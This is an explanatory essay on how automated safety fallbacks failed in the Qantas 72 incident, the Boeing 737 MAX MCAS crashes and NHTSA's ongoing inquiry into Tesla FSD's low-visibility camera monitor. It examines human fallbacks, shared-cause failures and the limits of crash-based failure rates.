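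The filter's designers had little reason to expect spikes in quick succession. The company that made the unit had not included that failure in its failure mode and effects analysis, and Airbus had seen very few spikes on any one flight. So someone was responsible for handling spikes and there was a planned response, but nobody had specified how many spikes the filter must withstand or how far apart they might be.

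A computer could have run every case of the missing test, but only if an engineer had first thought of testing two spikes. At 25 readings a second, two spikes of up to 1 second each, starting up to 2 seconds apart, can combine in about 25 × 25 × 50 = 31,250 ways. Airbus told the ATSB that nobody could practically test every combination of inputs to such a complex system.

The faulty unit also gave little warning. Its processor sometimes attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, so the unit could send some other measurement as an angle of attack. Its self-tests did not check for this kind of error, and it marked the false angles as valid. It did report a fault in the part that measures the aircraft's motion. The crew therefore saw many alerts in the two minutes before the dive, but none indicated a problem with the flight controls.

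The ATSB never established what triggered the fault. It considered software errors, temperature, vibration and radio interference unlikely, and it had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip. A filter therefore has to handle faults whose cause is unknown.

After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for the fault and redesigned the filter. It also checked how the computers handled other measurements and found several weaknesses in how they dealt with repeated spikes, none of them significant. The unit's maker agreed to improve its self-tests.

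### One sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both accidents began with a false angle-of-attack reading.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and at a high angle of attack they tend to push the nose up further. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), MCAS became active when the pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack measured by either sensor exceeded a threshold.

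The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS needed a high reading from only one. On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20° more than the right one throughout. On the Ethiopian flight, the difference reached 59°. Comparing the two readings would have exposed faults that large. MCAS could have stayed off whenever the sensors disagreed, even without a way to tell which one was wrong.

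MCAS moved the Lion Air aircraft's nose down for about 10 seconds. The crew corrected this with the switches that adjust the stabiliser. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully correct the last few movements.

The Ethiopian crew appear to have disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor, which was the right way to stop MCAS. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. The recorded data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. The NTSB took this account from the preliminary accident reports.

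MCAS worked as designed in both accidents, responding to a false angle reading as if it were correct. A learned model that relied on a single, unchecked source of data would have the same weakness, however well its developers had trained it.

### The pilots as the fallback

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake and relied on the pilots to deal with it. It assumed that they would easily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counteract it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

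On these assumptions, Boeing rated a false activation in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". That rating determined how strict the safety requirements for the supporting equipment had to be, so Boeing's confidence in the pilots lowered its requirements for everything else, including the sensors. Abbaspour and colleagues found a similar effect in their motorway example, where relying on the driver meant that the AI module had no safety requirement.

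Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the angle-of-attack sensor failure behind the movement. A real failure also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to recognise several problems at once, not just the stabiliser movement tested in the simulator.

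So the same broken sensor caused the emergency and made it harder for the pilots to handle. The beta-factor calculation for cameras and lidar applies here too, because a fallback is not independent if a shared cause can weaken it. If an engineer had measured c, the share of episodes caught in time, with calm pilots and a single clear symptom, the result would have been far too high for the real failure.

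The Indonesian investigators, quoted in The Independent, found that the manuals and training did not cover MCAS, which made the problem hard for the pilots on the first accident flight to diagnose. Their final report states that Boeing's assumptions about the crew, who were the human fallback, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect" (AIN, 2019).

On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the same sensor was just as wrong, and a different crew landed safely after disconnecting the motor. This gives some support to the defence that the pilots should have coped. However, that crew solved the problem with help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit, which Boeing's assumptions did not include. Even this crew briefly reconnected the motor, which brought the problem back.

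That flight was also a chance to prevent the accident. The captain reported the speed and altitude alerts after landing, but the airline used the aircraft again the next morning. The Indonesian investigators listed nine main contributing factors, including Boeing's design, poor maintenance and poor teamwork in the cockpit.

The NTSB made seven recommendations. One was that manufacturers who rely on pilots to respond quickly and correctly should consider every alert the same failure could produce. Another was for displays that show pilots which action matters most when many alerts appear together. The NTSB cited the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes set off a series of messages that did not help the crew find the cause or the right procedure.

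### Tesla's cameras and the software that checks them

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and follows a route while the driver watches the road. It uses learned models to interpret camera images, so this case is more like the pedestrian detector case than the two aircraft cases are.

Tesla cars used to combine cameras with radar, but in mid-2021 the company began to switch to cameras alone. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, justified the switch at the time by saying that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. A poor second sensor can make a system worse, for example by reporting obstacles that do not exist. But fog and glare affect radar much less than cameras, so the switch removed a sensor that could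 have kept working when the cameras did not.

As part of the change, Tesla introduced what the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) calls a degradation detection system. This runtime monitor has to detect when glare, fog or dust has made the camera images too poor to rely on, and then warn the driver. Without radar, the software has to assess image quality mainly from the images themselves.

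NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA has to complete this step before it can seek a recall.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first phase of the investigation, lists nine crashes. The agency learned of two from Tesla and seven from the media or from the crash reports that companies must file under a federal order. Two of the crashes are listed as involving injuries, with one person killed and one hurt. The fatal crash is probably one of those two, although some news reports count it separately. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

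In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA saw that the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The monitor and the model can therefore fail together. Fog or glare makes it harder for the model to detect another car. If the model misses it and the monitor accepts the same images, the vehicle doesn't respond to the other car and nothing prompts the driver to take over.

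Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash to the agency. The crash had happened on November 28, 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, though an earlier alert could change a crash without preventing it. On the same analysis, the other six would probably have happened anyway.

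Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", a more direct way of reading the camera sensors that it says eliminates the effect of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the notice that opened its engineering analysis, NHTSA raised concerns about both the original monitor and the updated version.

### What NHTSA has established so far

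Some press reports present NHTSA's suspicions as conclusions. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, for example, states that the agency "found" that the monitor fails to warn drivers. NHTSA itself writes that the data "raise concerns" and calls the problem an "alleged defect".

| Statement | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| There were nine crashes, with one death | Tesla, mandatory crash reports and the media | NHTSA's count of known cases |
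| Alerts came late or not at all | NHTSA's review of the crashes | A preliminary observation |
| The monitor has a safety defect | The same review | An allegation under investigation |
| The update might have affected three crashes | Tesla's analysis | NHTSA has asked for the data behind it |
| There may be more crashes of this kind | Gaps in Tesla's records | NHTSA's belief, with no estimate of the number |

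The last row concerns Tesla's records. The company told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly.

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla has to list the conditions in which FSD keeps driving, those in which it hands over to the driver, and those it can't recognise. It also has to state how long FSD takes to issue an alert after fog or glare comes into view, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. A table allocating responsibility would have needed this information from the start.

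NHTSA also wants to know how Tesla reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these changes made the software miss more real problems. It asks about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to all nine crashes. From the title alone, outsiders can't tell whether the document argues for radar, describes a test or means something else.

Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 answers, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved their deadline from August 12 to September 23. The eight include the details of each crash, the design of the driver alerts and the changes to reduce false braking, which are the answers most relevant to whether drivers had a fair chance.

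The inquiry still appears to be open as of December 2026, with no recall. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, about a crash in October, described it as ongoing. According to Electrek, NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which for this one would mean by September 2027.

### Whether the driver could have stepped in

Tesla says FSD requires drivers to pay attention and intervene when necessary. Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgraded inquiry.

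This defence is stronger than it may seem, because drivers see the same fog and low sun as the cameras and don't need an alert to know that visibility is poor. They can take over at any time by braking. The California Highway Patrol took a similar view of the law after the October crash, stating that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of their responsibility.

But a driver can be legally responsible and still be a poor fallback. Whether the fallback works depends on how much time the driver has. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 miles per hour, or 26.8 metres per second, towards a stationary vehicle. The driver takes t seconds to respond to an alert and then brakes at a metres per second squared. The distance the car needs is:

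d = v t + v² / (2a)

Assuming a response time of 2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 26.8 metres per second needs 26.8 × 2 + 26.8² / 10 ≈ 125 metres to stop. The alert must therefore come at least 4.7 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. If it comes 1 second before, the car hits the vehicle at full speed because the driver has not yet braked. NHTSA has not published the times for the nine crashes, but "immediately before" suggests they were short.

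The calculation also shows why the alert can't wait for an obstacle. The car needs about 125 metres to stop, so if visibility is 100 metres, even an attentive driver who sees a vehicle as soon as it appears will hit it. The car has to slow down, or the driver has to take over, when the fog begins. This is possible if the monitor reacts to thick fog early enough, but not if it reacts only when the model stops detecting the car in front.

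Drivers could make that decision themselves, but they would need to know which conditions the cameras can't handle. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for that list. While FSD keeps steering smoothly, a driver may reasonably assume that the cameras are still working well enough. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for intervening.

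Tesla's conflicting public statements make the driver's job harder, because drivers need to be told consistently to take over in conditions such as fog. Tesla's website states in small print that drivers must actively supervise FSD. But when someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla also wrote that FSD can drive in a whiteout, when snow hides almost everything. NHTSA has asked whether these statements are accurate.

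In 2024, Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. A driver who is looking at the road, as Tesla requires, is more likely to notice a sound than a yellow message on a screen. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, and NHTSA has asked the company for its reasons and any tests.

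Some drivers may not be watching the road at all. In the October crash, a Tesla drove into a closed section of motorway in California and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active, and there is no evidence that poor visibility played a part. If his account is true, he had left the car to drive unsupervised, although its design still required him to watch the road.

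The people in the three cases had very different chances to step in:

| Case | Warning | Time | What the person could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Many alerts, none about the flight controls | None before the dive | Nothing for about 1.8 seconds, then recover |
| Lion Air 610 | Many alerts, none that identified MCAS | More than six minutes | Disconnect the motor, if they found the cause |
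| Tesla crashes | None, or one immediately before the crash | Not published | Brake, if they saw the danger themselves |

The Lion Air crew had by far the most time and still did not find the solution. A safety case that relies on a person therefore has to show that the person will know what is wrong and have time to act. In each case, the designers could have checked this beforehand by reproducing the real failure for ordinary users, with the same alerts or lack of alerts.

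### How often the same safeguards worked

Investigators choose these cases because something went wrong, so their reports can't show how well a safeguard works overall. In more than 28 million flight hours, the Qantas accident was the only known case in which the filter let false angles cause a dive. That is about 3.6 per 100 million hours, which the ATSB judged acceptable under the regulations for a hazard of this severity. It is also about 36 times Airbus's stricter target of one per billion hours, although a single event is weak evidence for any rate.

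The ATSB could also look at flights on which the fault occurred without the dive. The units had produced repeated spikes like these three times in 128 million hours of operation. One of the other two occasions, in 2006, involved the same unit in the same aircraft. The filter therefore failed on one of the three known flights that tested it. That figure is much less reassuring than one in 28 million hours, but it is a better guide to how the filter handled this failure.

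Similarly, the pilots saved one of the three 737 MAX flights on which a false angle-of-attack reading is known to have activated MCAS. Three flights are far too few to estimate how most crews would have done. Investigators might also never have examined the flight that landed safely if the same aircraft had not crashed the next day.

Nobody outside Tesla can estimate even a rough failure rate for the monitor, because only the company could know how often FSD meets poor visibility or how often the monitor gives a timely warning. If one missed warning in 100 ends in a crash, nine crashes would mean about 900 missed warnings. The crash reports would then be consistent with a monitor that caught only 10% of cases, if the cars had met such conditions 1,000 times, or 99.91%, if they had met them a million times.

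The nine may not be all the crashes either. In a letter about Tesla's safety data, Senator Markey's office argues that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to the company, so Tesla's figures may leave out some of the worst cases. This is a politician's criticism rather than an NHTSA finding, but Tesla acknowledges that damage to a car's communication systems may prevent it from recording an event. NHTSA also lists no owner complaints in the engineering analysis, so its count includes crashes but no occasions when a driver noticed the problem and braked in time.

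The reports also cannot show what a different design would have done. Jalopnik argues that radar might have detected obstacles the cameras missed. That is plausible for a car hidden by fog, but testing it would require replaying the same situations with radar data, which cars without radar did not record.

Outsiders have little chance of settling these questions. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes more deaths in which one of Tesla's systems was reportedly active, and notes that the public can learn little from the redacted federal records. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the monthly distance driven in each mode since July 2024, and for the number of correct, false and missed detections by two versions of the monitor. With those numbers, NHTSA could begin to estimate how often the monitor works, but Tesla may ask the agency to keep them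 confidential.
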